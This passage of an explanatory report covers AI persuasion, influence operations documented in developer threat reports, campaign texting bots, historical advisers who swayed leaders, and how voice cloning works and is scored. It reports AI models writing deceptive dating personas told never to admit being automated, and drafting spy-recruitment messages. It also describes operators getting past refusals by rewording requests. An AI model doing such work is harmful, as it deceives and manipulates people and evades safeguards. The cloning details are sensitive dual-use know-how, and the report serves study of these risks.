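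Gemini 2.5 Flash, itself one of the five models studied, then checked each reply for 40 techniques. When nobody had asked for persuasion, it found at least one technique in 7,654 of 7,657 replies. Logical appeal was the most common, appearing in 68.9% of replies, followed by framing (presenting information in a way that emphasises one side), in 34.3%. Encouragement appeared in 53.1% of replies about mental health, compared with 19.6% overall. The user's style made little difference.

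The near-universal figure mostly reflects what the researchers counted, which included logical appeals. A chatbot makes one whenever it gives a reason for its advice, and an adviser who gave no reasons would be worse. Poungpeth and colleagues acknowledge that a message can use a technique without being persuasive. Their study had no real users, so it could not measure whether anyone changed their mind.

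Their comparison with people is more informative. Among 372 popular Reddit comments on the same posts, 63.4% contained a technique and only 22.6% contained a logical appeal. People relied more on negative emotion and personal testimony than the AI systems did, and only people made threats. But a long reply has more chances to include a technique than a short comment, so length may partly explain the gap between 63.4% for people and nearly 100% for the AI systems.

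Telling the models to persuade made framing 18.4 percentage points more common in their replies and cut prompts for the user to reflect by 17.6 points, to 3.7% of replies. If a deputy minister's chatbot had secret instructions to support the export rule, she might therefore notice nothing false or pushy, but she would get more one-sided descriptions and fewer questions about her own views.

### Campaigns that people run with AI

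Most of the evidence on deliberate misuse comes from the companies that make the models. Anthropic, which makes Claude, describes nine influence operations in its threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). An influence operation is an organised, usually covert effort by a state or group to shape what others believe or decide. The customers and operators of these nine included governments, state media, advertising firms and an exiled opposition movement.

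Anthropic rated eight of the nine operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One (content confined to one community on one platform) to Category Six. It placed one operation in Category One, three in Two, three in Three and one in Four. It did not rate the ninth, which produced articles and scripts for Russian state media. The Category Four operation wrote pro-Russian material for a radio station in the Central African Republic, which broadcast it daily. Its reach came from the station's existing audience rather than from Claude. A French advertising firm used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, and most of those that Anthropic identified drew little visible response.

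Some of the operations targeted people with power. One, which Anthropic links to officials of the United Arab Emirates, compiled personal files on 18 members of the European Parliament and on journalists. It also wrote testimony for two people to give at the UN Human Rights Council as apparently independent witnesses. Anthropic describes such testimony as delivered in its summary of trends, but says in its account of the case that it cannot confirm whether the testimony or the files reached their intended audiences. A Turkish company's platform for Malaysian politics included a request for a million artificial views on the prime minister's account. Like the letters that language models wrote to American legislators, such fake popularity could mislead politicians about what voters want.

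OpenAI's findings are similar. Its report *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes accounts in Russia that used ChatGPT to promote a supposed think tank, the International Burke Institute. The institute claimed famous scholars as its experts and published an index of national sovereignty that favoured Russia. OpenAI checked 36 of the institute's articles and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. Most of the posts got few views, though the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed the operation at the low end of Category Three.

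Such an institute could be useful even with a small audience. A researcher preparing a minister's briefing might find the index and cite it, which would give the index more influence than thousands of views from strangers. The Breakout Scale would probably not capture this influence unless the citation became public.

One China-linked campaign blamed data centres for rising electricity bills in the United States, and another attacked American tariffs. OpenAI reports in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) that most of the posts it found from these campaigns attracted little or no engagement.

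These failures are consistent with the experiments in which AI was highly persuasive. Participants in those experiments were paid to talk with an AI that could answer their objections, while most of the operations used AI to write short posts and articles that strangers could scroll past.

### Operations that held conversations

A few operations did use AI to talk to people. One, which Anthropic links to the Iranian opposition group MEK, had Claude read about 8,400 posts by a real activist to copy his writing style. Claude then held live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know they were talking to an AI-assisted account. The contacts trusted the activist, so the AI did not have to earn their trust. The operators also sent a made-up news headline to more than 30 of the contacts at once.

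Another case looks more like the recruitment of a spy. An operator aligned with the Chinese government used Claude to approach people in Syria who might have access to Uyghur armed units and offer them money for information. The operator did not speak Arabic, so Claude drafted messages in Syrian dialect and translated the replies as they arrived. It also played an expert who checked whether the deception was convincing. Claude refused some of the most serious requests, including one for covert interrogation. Anthropic does not say whether anyone agreed to provide information.

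The largest of these operations was a fraud by a Chinese studio that ran more than 20 dating apps, on which about three in four profiles were AI personas. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 personas and at least 25,000 people who talked to them. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages in that time, an average of up to 94 per person. In its prompt, the studio instructed the personas never to admit that they were automated. Real workers handled video calls, and users had to buy credits to keep talking.

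That many messages suggests that plenty of people stayed in the conversation, but it doesn't show how many were deceived, how much they spent, or whether human scammers would have done better. The software tracked users who had begun to suspect a bot, so at least some probably did. Criminals also use cloned voices to defraud people.

### Texting voters

Some American campaigns now use AI to talk to voters openly. Tom Carroll's company Convos sends mass texts and has a chatbot answer the replies. According to Deseret News (2026), the chatbot's model draws only on the candidate's website, past remarks and talking points. Convos worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and aimed for more than 100 in 2026. By July it had reached about half that number (OPB, *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, 2026).

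A competitor, Vector Political, told the same reporters that it had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. It said that 5–10% of people reply and that 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts. At those rates, 5 to 20 of every 1,000 people texted would have an exchange that long. This supports Hackenburg and colleagues' suggestion that the main obstacle may be getting people to talk at all. It also means that an average effect from an experiment would apply to only a small fraction of the electorate.

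Voters who text with a campaign may not know that an AI is answering. *aKillion & Subtext launch AI texting tool for campaigns* (Mitchell, 2026) describes IONCandidate, which replies by text in the candidate's own style and passes sensitive exchanges to staff. The candidate has approved this, so no impostor is involved, but a voter could still think she had heard from the candidate. Disclosing the AI might do campaigns little harm. In Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*, one vendor says that some people have longer conversations when they know they are talking to an AI, though he admits that his evidence is anecdotal.

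The companies count texts, replies and conversations, not changed votes. A campaign could learn more by choosing at random which voters the chatbot contacts, then comparing their turnout with that of the voters it doesn't contact. American electoral records show who voted, but the campaign would need a survey to find out whom they voted for.

### What the companies' records leave out

These reports count accounts, articles, views and followers, but none measured whether the operations changed what their targets believed or did. The Breakout Scale mainly measures how far content spread. Anthropic says that it can no longer observe an influence operation directly once the operation goes live, and that it then relies on public research and other companies' data.

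Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and says that they are not typical misuse, so they probably overstate the average operator's skill. But it shut down several operations before they could build an audience, so their recorded reach is smaller than it might have become. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says that the company had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. That figure includes hacking and ordinary scams, and it depends on what OpenAI looked for, found and decided to publish.

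Developers' reports omit the operators whom no company caught, who may be the most careful ones. An operator who runs an open model on his own computers leaves no record with a developer, and OpenAI notes that China's strategy for covert online operations emphasises such locally run models. A refusal may also only send a user to another model. ChatGPT declined to help someone linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), but other models were available to him. When Claude refused requests from the Malaysian operation, the operators negotiated milder wording and carried on.

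The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published before most of these cases were public, concluded that the use of AI for manipulation was documented but not yet widespread, and that it might grow as the models improved. The later reports fit that assessment. They add many cases but can't show how widespread manipulation is, because nobody knows what share of it the companies detect.

### What developers test before release

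OpenAI used to rate each major model's persuasiveness before releasing it. In one test, people read arguments by a model and by users of the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, without knowing which was which, and rated how persuasive they seemed. OpenAI did not ask them whether the arguments had changed their minds. Its o1 model did better than roughly 80–90% of the human arguments. OpenAI rated o1's persuasion risk as "medium", the highest rating at which its rules then allowed a release.

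In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories of severe risk that it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide what safeguards a model needs. It said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, its limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. Under the revised framework, OpenAI tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. The last condition fits an AI persuading a commander to fire on the wrong target much better than it fits a gradual shift in public opinion, which other people have time to notice and argue against.

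OpenAI chose instead to investigate misuse, and its threat reports come from those investigations. Investigations can stop operators the company has found, but they start only after someone has begun to misuse a model. A test before release could show that a model is more persuasive while the company still has time to change it.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets the levels of capability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. A model reaches the new threshold if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm on a large scale. The company said the addition built on its research into how generative AI manipulates people. In its November 2025 safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, it concluded that the model had not reached the threshold.

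Such a threshold is difficult to test. In a study of more than 10,000 participants, Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used manipulative tactics did not reliably predict how well it changed people's beliefs or behaviour. A developer therefore has to test the model on people rather than just count its tactics, as the audit of everyday conversations did. The threshold also concerns misuse, so it does not fit an agent like AISI's, which nobody had directed at the maintainer. Google DeepMind deals separately with models that might act against their operators' wishes.

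### What EU law forbids

European rules bring some of this testing back. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that makers of the most capable models must assess, and specifically mentions the targeting of high-stakes decision-makers. OpenAI signed the code three months after dropping persuasion from its own list, and Anthropic and Google signed it too.

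The AI Act has banned some manipulative systems since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It applies even if the company did not intend the distortion. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

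However, the technique must also lead someone to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and it must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. An experiment can show that a technique changed a group's decisions by comparing the group with a control group. But no such comparison is possible for a single minister who approved a licence, and she may sincerely believe that she would have approved it anyway.

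## Historical cases of advisers who swayed leaders

Historians cannot run a controlled experiment to test whether an adviser changed a leader's decision, but letters, schedules and trial evidence sometimes show what the leader intended before receiving the advice. Such records exist for three advisers who held no government office: Grigori Rasputin, who advised the last Russian tsar and his wife; Choi Soon-sil, a friend of President Park Geun-hye of South Korea; and Joan Quigley, an astrologer whom Nancy Reagan consulted while her husband was president of the United States.

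### Rasputin and the imperial couple

Rasputin was a Siberian peasant with a reputation as a holy man, though he had no position in the church. He won admirers among bishops and the nobility, and two grand duchesses presented him to Tsar Nicholas II and Empress Alexandra in 1905 and 1906. The couple's son, Alexei, had haemophilia, and several witnesses confirmed that he recovered when Rasputin was with him. 1914-1918-online's *Siberia to St Petersburg* suggests that Rasputin may have happened to arrive as the bleeding was ending, or may have calmed the boy enough to lower his blood pressure. Alexandra believed that his prayers had saved her son. She and Nicholas kept seeing him even when ministers and security chiefs reported his behaviour in bathhouses and bars to them.

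Rasputin's motives are harder to establish. Businessmen seeking contracts and wives seeking promotions for their husbands filled his waiting room. The Historical Association writes that he stopped healing people for free because he needed money for drink. He also had reason to want friendly ministers and police chiefs, since hostile ones kept reporting on him.

In 1915 Nicholas left for the front to command the army, and Alexandra took over much of the government's business in the capital. She sent him Rasputin's recommendations by letter. Over the next seventeen months Russia had four prime ministers and five interior ministers. According to the historian Orlando Figes, people in that period rose fastest through Rasputin's patronage and fell fastest by criticizing him.

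Rasputin's influence is easiest to follow in the appointment of Alexander Protopopov as interior minister. Tsaritsa Alexandra passed on Rasputin's recommendation in September 1916. Nicholas replied on the 9th that the idea had taken him by surprise, that Rasputin's opinions of people were "sometimes very strange", and that he had to be careful with high offices (*Tsar Nicholas to Tsaritsa Alexandra letters*). The next day he telegraphed "It shall be done", which the letters' editor takes to mean the appointment.

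This is about as close as history gets to the opinion ratings that experimenters collect before and after a conversation. But Rasputin was not Protopopov's only supporter. The politician Mikhail Rodzianko had long suggested him for minister of trade, which gave Nicholas another reason to think him capable. The prime minister, Boris Stürmer, also came to headquarters on the 10th and may have discussed Protopopov with Nicholas. According to the editor, Alexandra fought successfully in early December to keep Protopopov in office, after she and Nicholas had spent several days together that Nicholas called difficult.

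Dominic Lieven, another historian, argues that there is no evidence that Rasputin had a significant political role outside church affairs. In his view, society gossip and Rasputin's own drunken boasting exaggerated his influence. The rapid turnover of ministers had a simpler cause: few administrators both supported the autocracy and could work with the Duma, Russia's parliament. Nicholas also went against Rasputin's advice on important matters. He ignored Rasputin's prediction that war with Germany would drown Russia in blood, and in November 1916 he replaced Stürmer with Alexander Trepov although Rasputin and Alexandra objected. Papers Past's *Royal Letters* describes letters from 1916 in which Nicholas told his wife military secrets and begged her not to share them even with Rasputin.

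The letters fit a view between these two. Rasputin could get a candidate considered, and Alexandra's persistence could help get him appointed, but Nicholas could still refuse them both. Many Russians believed that Rasputin ruled the country, and that belief damaged the monarchy whether or not it was true.

### Choi Soon-sil and Park Geun-hye

Choi's father, Choi Tae-min, led a religious sect and befriended Park in the 1970s, after an assassin killed her mother. IACL-AIDC Blog's *Impeachment of the President as Revolution under the Rule of Law* (2020) describes his daughter as a lifelong confidant of Park who acted in a personal capacity. JURIST's *South Korea ex-president’s confidante sentenced and fined* (2018) reports that the public had not heard of Choi until late 2016, when it emerged that she had been editing Park's speeches and choosing her clothes.

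South Korea's Constitutional Court removed Park from office on 10 March 2017. *The Impeachment Opinion, Annotated*, by the blogger TK (2017), translates the ruling that the court read out that day. The court found that one of Park's secretaries had passed confidential papers to Choi from January 2013 to April 2016. The papers included reports on appointments and cabinet meetings, and notes for a meeting with the US Secretary of State. Choi gave her opinion on the papers, edited some of them and altered Park's schedule. She also recommended people for public posts, some of whom later helped her make money.

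Choi's requests are easiest to trace where money was involved. Park had an aide set up two foundations for culture and sport, and large companies paid 77.4 billion won into them. Park and Choi then controlled the foundations' hiring and spending. One foundation gave work to Playground, an advertising company that Choi owned. At Choi's request, Park also had the aide demand that the telecoms company KT hire two particular people to work on its advertising. KT later made Playground its agency, with contracts worth 6.8 billion won.

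In the KT case, the court could trace the request from Choi to Park, then to Park's aide, and then to the company. It had less evidence of Choi's influence on government policy. Its ruling lists the kinds of document that Choi saw and edited, but not what any policy would have been without her. The court also rejected a charge that Park had punished two culture ministry officials for hindering Choi. It accepted that the officials' careers had suffered, but did not think the evidence established why.

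The criminal courts also rejected some of the charges. Daum's *Park Geun-hye convicted of bribery but not abuse of authority* reports that the Supreme Court interpreted abuse of power strictly, though it upheld most of Park's other convictions. In January 2021 the court confirmed her 20-year sentence, according to DW's *South Korea ex-president Park's jail term upheld* (2021). Choi's sentence fell from 20 years to 18 after the Supreme Court cleared her of some counts, as KBS World's *Oberstes Gericht bestätigt 18-jährige Haftstrafe für Vertraute von Ex-Präsidentin Park* reports.

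These rulings do not establish how much persuading Park needed. She may have been glad to do favours for an old friend, in which case Choi only had to ask. The Constitutional Court put more weight on secrecy. Park had hidden Choi's role, denied it when questioned, and attacked people for asking, which kept parliament and the press from checking what she did. The secrecy also meant that officials who disagreed with Choi's edits could not easily argue with her about them.

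### Joan Quigley and the Reagans

Nancy Reagan began to consult the astrologer Joan Quigley regularly after a gunman shot and nearly killed her husband in March 1981. She had heard that Quigley's charts had marked that day as dangerous, and she wanted to know which days would be safe. Quigley lived in San Francisco and gave most of her advice by phone. Nancy Reagan passed Quigley's preferred dates on to the president's staff.

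Donald Regan, a former White House chief of staff, revealed in his memoir *For the Record* (1988) that Nancy Reagan had used astrology to schedule the president's activities. He wrote that he had kept a calendar on his desk with good days in green, bad days in red and doubtful ones in yellow to plan the president's movements. Nancy Reagan acknowledged the practice in *My Turn* (1989) but denied that it had affected political decisions. Her husband also denied that it had influenced policy.

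Quigley claimed much more. In *What Does Joan Say?* (1990), she took credit for the timing of most of the president's important appearances, and for softening his attitude to the Soviet Union before he met Mikhail Gorbachev. Regan's account at least partly supports the first claim. She is the only source for the second, and the change in his attitude has more obvious explanations, including Gorbachev's own conduct and the advice of George Shultz, the secretary of state, who favoured negotiation.

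Regan and Quigley both had reasons to exaggerate Quigley's influence. Regan had lost his job after clashing with Nancy Reagan, and Quigley had a book to sell. The Reagans had just as much reason to play her influence down. But controlling a leader's schedule can matter even if the adviser never mentions policy. Regan complained that astrologically bad dates kept the president out of public view in early 1987, when he needed to answer questions about secret arms sales to Iran.

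### Forty years of White House meetings

Most advisers are officials whose influence never becomes a scandal. *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making* (Jost, Kertzer, Min and Schub, 2024) uses records of 2,685 meetings between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. Of these, 791 were formal meetings of the National Security Council and the rest were informal. The records contain 104,504 separate contributions by 1,134 people.

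The researchers wanted to know whether hawkish advisers, those more inclined to favour force, led presidents to make more aggressive decisions. Judging how hawkish advisers were from what they recommended in the meetings would have been circular, so the researchers used Cold War surveys in which members of the foreign policy elite had answered questions about the use of force. They trained a statistical model to predict the answers from details such as party, age and military service, then used it to estimate how hawkish each person in the meetings was.

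Coders also identified 950 decisions about adversaries, of which 702 were conflictual (anything from a threat to the use of force) and 248 were cooperative. The researchers then estimated how the number of conflictual decisions in a meeting depended on the advisers in it, giving more weight to those who spoke more often:

expected conflictual decisions = exp(a + b × advisers' hawkishness + other factors)

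In this kind of model, a given rise in hawkishness multiplies the expected number of conflictual decisions instead of adding a fixed amount. Moving from the most dovish group of advisers to the most hawkish more than tripled that number. The average was about one conflictual decision in every four meetings. If one were expected in eight meetings with the most dovish group, more than three would be expected in eight meetings with the most hawkish. Most real changes of staff are less extreme and would make a smaller difference.

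At least 82% of the variation in advisers' hawkishness was among those who served under the same president, so presidents did not simply choose advisers who shared their outlook. In a sample of 258 meetings, presidents asked advisers for information or opinions in about a third of their contributions, and 64% of the meetings included some disagreement. The presidents' own hawkishness had no systematic link with the decisions, but eight presidents are too few to rule one out.

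Nobody assigned the advisers at random, so a president who already wanted to act aggressively might have invited more hawks. The researchers adjusted for the subject under discussion and compared meetings under the same president. They also found a similar pattern when they ignored attendance and looked only at who held the most senior posts. These checks make that explanation less likely but don't rule it out. The study also doesn't show whether advisers changed a president's mind or supplied an opinion on a subject he had not thought about. It covers only one country, where advisers could usually disagree with the president without fear of prison. Jost and his colleagues expect advisers to matter less under dictators who punish dissent.

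Advisers can also affect decisions by making it politically risky to ignore them. The political scientist Elizabeth Saunders examines this in her book *The Insiders' Game*. In *Shaping National Security Decisions*, Karlin (2026) describes the book as an account of how legislators, military leaders and senior civilian officials shape national security decisions. A general who opposes a withdrawal can leak his objections or criticise the president in public. The president may then grant some of the general's demands, such as more troops or a later date, without being persuaded by the general's arguments.

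In *No Substitute for Experience*, Saunders (2017) also concludes that experienced advisers do not make up for an inexperienced president, partly because a president must supervise the work he delegates, and an inexperienced one is less able to tell when his advisers' plans have gone wrong. She compares George H. W. Bush with his son George W. Bush. Each fought a war against Iraq with some of the same advisers, including Dick Cheney and Colin Powell, but the father had far more experience of foreign policy.

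Jost and his colleagues tested whether experience protects a leader from being swayed, and found that hawkish advisers had no less effect under experienced presidents. This is compatible with the earlier finding if experience helps a president notice a bad plan but leaves him just as dependent on others for information.

### Conditions that recur, and cases where they failed

Rasputin, Choi and Quigley shared several advantages. Each reached the leader privately and repeatedly over several years, either directly or through a spouse, and each was partly shielded from rival advisers who might have argued back. Rasputin and Quigley offered relief from fear for a family member's life, and Choi offered an old friend's loyalty. Much of their advice also matched what the leader already wanted. However, leaders have rejected advice under each of these conditions.

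Nobody had more private or more frequent contact with Tsar Nicholas II than his wife, Alexandra. She numbered her letters to him, and by June 1916 the count had passed 500. Even so, he made Trepov prime minister against her wishes.

Meeting a leader's need did not guarantee that an adviser could persuade him either. Rasputin had been treating Alexei for years when he warned against war in 1914, and the warning failed. Nicholas and Alexandra may have trusted him to heal their son, but the Tsar did not have to trust his advice on Germany.

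Edith Wilson failed to sway her husband, Woodrow Wilson, on the Treaty of Versailles, even though she controlled who could see him after his stroke in October 1919. In *My Memoir* (1939), she describes begging him to accept the Senate's reservations so that the treaty could pass. He refused, and the Senate rejected it. She had constant private contact with him and hardly any competition, but she was asking him to give up something he had staked his presidency on.

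That suggests advice has to match what the leader wants, though Protopopov's appointment fits this pattern less well, since Nicholas had doubts and gave way. Even welcome advice can fail. In December 1916 Nicholas and Alexandra both wanted to get rid of the Duma. When she asked him to change the date it would reconvene, he replied that he could not, because a proclamation due in the next day's newspapers had already fixed it.

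An AI adviser could meet some of the same conditions, though this is only an analogy. A minister who consults a chatbot every evening has private and repeated contact with it. It may meet a need, by drafting her letters or reassuring her before a difficult vote, and if it is sycophantic, its advice will tend to fit what she already wants. She can keep it from being isolated from rivals by letting her private secretary read the conversations and object. Leaders have ignored human advisers under each of these conditions, so the analogy cannot be used to estimate how often she would follow the chatbot's advice.

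### Which advisers get remembered

Famous cases are a poor guide to how often advisers succeed, because people remember the cases where they suspected influence. Suppose that 200 confidants had private access to a leader and ten of them changed an important decision. If historians write mostly about those ten, private access will appear in every story, even though it worked only one time in twenty. To find out whether access helps, we would need to know about the other 190, and about advisers who succeeded without it. But a leader who ignores a friend's suggestion over dinner seldom writes it down. We know that Nicholas ignored some of Rasputin's advice from the letters he and his wife wrote to each other almost every day while they were apart.

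Access can also result from agreement rather than cause it. President Lyndon Johnson shut his vice-president, Hubert Humphrey, out of discussions on Vietnam in 1965 after Humphrey opposed escalating the war. Anyone who looked only at the later meetings would see Johnson taking the advice of the people in the room. Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Advisors*, likewise note that leaders design the decision-making process to regulate how much influence their advisers have.

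The order of events sometimes helps show whether an adviser swayed a decision. Kim Keon Hee, the wife of a later South Korean president, was charged with accepting a watch in return for supporting a robot dog business. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Supreme Court upholds Kim Keon Hee's five-year sentence for taking bribes* reports that an appeals court acquitted her on that count, partly because the main terms of the government's deal had effectively been settled before anyone bought the watch. Historians can apply the same test to advice, but only if they know when the leader decided.

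Successful advisers can escape notice too. Choi saw state papers for more than three years before most South Koreans had heard of her. The archive of White House meetings avoids part of the problem because it includes routine discussions as well as notorious ones. But it contains only recorded meetings that the president attended, so although it covers Reagan's years in office, it doesn't include Quigley's phone calls to Nancy Reagan.

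## How voice cloning works and how closely it copies a speaker

An impostor with a close enough clone of someone's voice can exploit a leader's trust in that person, rather than having to earn trust as Rasputin, Choi and Quigley did.

### Text-to-speech, conversion and cloning

*A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of software. Text-to-speech reads written words aloud, often in a stock voice like the one in a car's navigation system. Voice conversion makes one person's speech sound like someone else's while keeping the words. Voice cloning usually starts from text and a short recording of the person it copies. The caller who posed as the finance minister could have typed his lines into a cloning program or spoken them through a conversion program.

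Early text-to-speech systems stitched together recorded fragments of speech, so each new voice needed its own large collection of recordings. In 2016 Google's WaveNet showed that a neural network could generate realistic sound waves. In 2023 Microsoft's VALL-E copied voices that were not in its training data, using only a few seconds of recorded speech from each. Most current systems can do the same with fewer mistakes.

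### From a recording to new speech

A cloning system first needs a description of the voice. One option is a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that summarises how the voice sounds. A separate neural network, trained to tell speakers apart, produces the embedding. *RSE-TTS* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses an embedding of 192 numbers. The other option is to give the system a recording of the speaker, usually with a transcript, and have it continue as though the same person were still talking. This keeps more detail about the voice, but noise and odd pauses in the recording can interfere with the new speech.

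Ma and colleagues' system also compresses the recording and its transcript into eight longer lists of numbers, which capture some of the speaker's delivery. From a recording of someone reading quickly, it produced speech 7.0% shorter than it did from the same person's normal reading. A slow reading made the speech 13.4% longer, and a high-pitched reading raised its pitch by about six semitones. If an impostor cloned the finance minister's voice from a conference speech, the clone might therefore sound as if it were addressing a hall.

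The system must also determine how the text should sound. Many systems convert the text into phonemes, the basic sounds of a language. Others take fragments of ordinary spelling and learn the pronunciation from examples, as Lian, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *dots.tts Technical Report*.

The next step is to predict the speech. Some systems do this with a codec, a program that compresses sound into numerical codes and can turn the codes back into sound. The codec in Ma and colleagues' system divides speech into slices of 80 milliseconds and describes each slice with 16 codes, so a four-second sentence becomes 50 slices and 800 codes. A codec language model then writes speech much as a chatbot writes text, by repeatedly predicting what comes next:

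p(c_t | c_1, …, c_{t−1}, text, voice sample)

Here c_t stands for the codes of slice t. The formula gives the probability of each possible next slice, given the slices so far, the text and the voice sample. The program chooses a slice according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats until the model predicts that the speech has ended.

A codec has a limited set of codes, so it has to round off some of the fine detail in a voice. Diffusion systems avoid this rounding. They start with random noise and remove a little of it at a time until only speech remains. Flow-based systems also start with noise, but they learn which way to move each number to turn the noise into speech:

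new value = old value + predicted direction × step size

Suppose one number in the noise is 2 and the matching number in real speech is 10. During training, the model learns that the direction is +8. When it generates speech, it has no target recording, so it estimates the direction from the text and the voice sample. If it estimates +8 every time, ten steps, each adding a tenth of that, or 0.8, will take the number from 2 to 10.

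Many systems combine these methods. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (Xiang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which a language model plans the speech and a flow-based model turns the plan into a spectrogram, a chart of how strong each frequency is at each moment. A third network, called a vocoder, turns the spectrogram into playable audio.

### How developers measure a copy

To check whether a clone sounds like the right person, developers usually compute speaker embeddings for the clone and for a real recording, then compare the two lists of numbers by their cosine similarity:

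similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds the results. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the two lists, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. If the real voice is (3, 4) and the clone is (4, 3), the top is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24, and each list has a length of 5. The similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. A voice at (−4, 3) would have a similarity of 0 to the real one. Different networks produce different embeddings, so their scores can't be compared with each other.

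Word error rate measures how closely the words in cloned speech match the text it was generated from. Speech-recognition software transcribes the speech, and developers count the wrong, missing or extra words as a share of the words in the text. One wrong word in a ten-word sentence gives a rate of 10%. The software also makes mistakes, so even real recordings do not score zero. For Chinese, developers usually count characters instead of words.

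Developers also ask people to rate how natural a clone sounds and how closely it resembles the speaker, often on a five-point scale. These panels can be small. *SemaVoice* (2026), for example, used 12 raters and 20 speech samples. When a clone is meant for conversation, developers also measure the delay before its first sound.

### Scores beside real recordings

Developers often compare their systems on a public test called Seed-TTS-Eval. According to *Confucius4-TTS* (2026), the test has 1,088 English and 2,020 Chinese samples, each pairing a recording of a speaker with a new sentence. Lian and colleagues say each system gets about three seconds of the speaker's voice. The table shows their results for their own system, dots.tts, and scores they collected for four others. The scores for real recordings come from *SynTTS-Commands* (2025).

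| Speech | English word errors | English similarity | Chinese character errors | Chinese similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | 2.14% | 0.734 | 1.26% | 0.755 |
| dots.tts | 1.30% | 0.771 | 0.94% | 0.810 |
| Seed-TTS | 2.25% | 0.762 | 1.12% | 0.796 |
| VoxCPM 2 | 1.84% | 0.753 | 0.97% | 0.795 |
| Qwen3-TTS | 1.23% | 0.717 | 1.22% | 0.770 |
| MiniMax-Speech | 1.65% | 0.692 | 0.83% | 0.783 |

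By these measures, the best clones do better than the real speakers. In both languages, dots.tts makes fewer errors than the people it copies, and its speech is closer to the sample than another recording of the same person is. Among newer systems, *FireRedTTS3* (2026) reports the lowest average error and the highest average similarity in its own comparison. *JoyAI-Voice 2.0* (2026), from the Chinese retailer JD.com, reports an average error of 2.51%, against 2.95% for dots.tts, on a test that includes deliberately difficult Chinese sentences, but its error on those sentences alone was 5.53%.

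This test provides three seconds of speech, and a longer sample can help. Ma and colleagues gave their system 3 to 24 seconds of speech from each of 30 speakers and compared each clone with a separate real recording of the same person. Average similarity rose from 0.378 with 3 seconds to 0.448 with 6, 0.518 with 12 and 0.569 with 24. They always took the speaker embedding from the 24-second recording, so the results may understate how much a system loses when it has only 3 seconds. A single speech by a finance minister would provide far more than 24 seconds.

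### What the similarity score misses

A clone can score higher for similarity to a person than the person's own voice does, probably in part because the test compares the clone with the very sample it copied. A person's voice sounds different across recordings, depending on mood, health and microphone, and a clone can reproduce how it sounded in that one sample. Comparing the clone with a different recording is a harder test. *Synthetic Twins* (2026) did this with Turkish speech and found an average similarity of 0.55 for clones, 0.70 for two real recordings of the same person, and 0.12 for stock voices. The clones covered about three quarters of the distance between a stock voice and the real speaker. At least some of them were made with XTTS, a 2024 system, so newer systems may do better.

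Developers also train some systems to raise the similarity score directly. JD.com's system generates several versions of a sentence, and the training reinforces those that score well on word accuracy and speaker similarity. In the later part of training, similarity counts five times as much as accuracy. Xiang and colleagues use a similar reward. Training on the score probably makes the clones better, but it may also teach a system to produce features that raise the score without making the voice sound more like the speaker to a human listener.

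In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) tested how well such scores match what people hear. They played pairs of recordings to 1,290 listeners and asked whether both came from the same person. The voices belonged to 100 American celebrities, and the clones came from Sonic 3, a commercial system made by Cartesia. The real recordings averaged about 12 seconds.

Listeners answered "same" for 69% of pairs of real recordings from one person. When one recording was a clone of that person, they answered "same" 59% of the time. For real recordings of two different people of the same gender, age group and accent group, they did so 26% of the time. The rate for clones was therefore about three quarters of the way from the rate for different speakers to the rate for the same speaker, as in the Turkish result. This similarity may be a coincidence, since the studies used different languages, systems and measures.

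Individual clones varied widely around the average. For 26% of the clone pairs, most listeners thought they were hearing two different people, while other clones convinced nearly everyone. Tang and Groh also found that high similarity scores overstate how alike a clone sounds, because listeners were less likely to answer "same" for synthetic voices than for real voices with the same high score.

In most trials, listeners could not name the celebrity they were hearing. A deputy minister who speaks to the finance minister every week knows his voice much better. Earlier research suggests that people who know a speaker are better at recognising that two recordings come from the same person. Her familiarity with his voice could help her notice that something is wrong, but it could also make her more likely to blame a small difference on a cold or a bad line.

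Automatic scores can rank systems in the wrong order. *Voxtral TTS* (2026) compared two models from ElevenLabs, a large commercial voice company. Flash v2.5 did better on most automatic measures, but v3 did better with human judges, particularly when it was asked for a specific emotion.

### Accents, habits and unfamiliar words

Voice cloning copies some speakers more closely than others. In *Acoustic and Perceptual Differences Between Standard and Accented Speech*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) cloned the voices of 20 people who spoke standard Mandarin and 20 who had strong regional accents. They gave the cloning services ElevenLabs, MiniMax and AnyVoice about 20 seconds of speech from each person, and 67 native Mandarin speakers rated the results.

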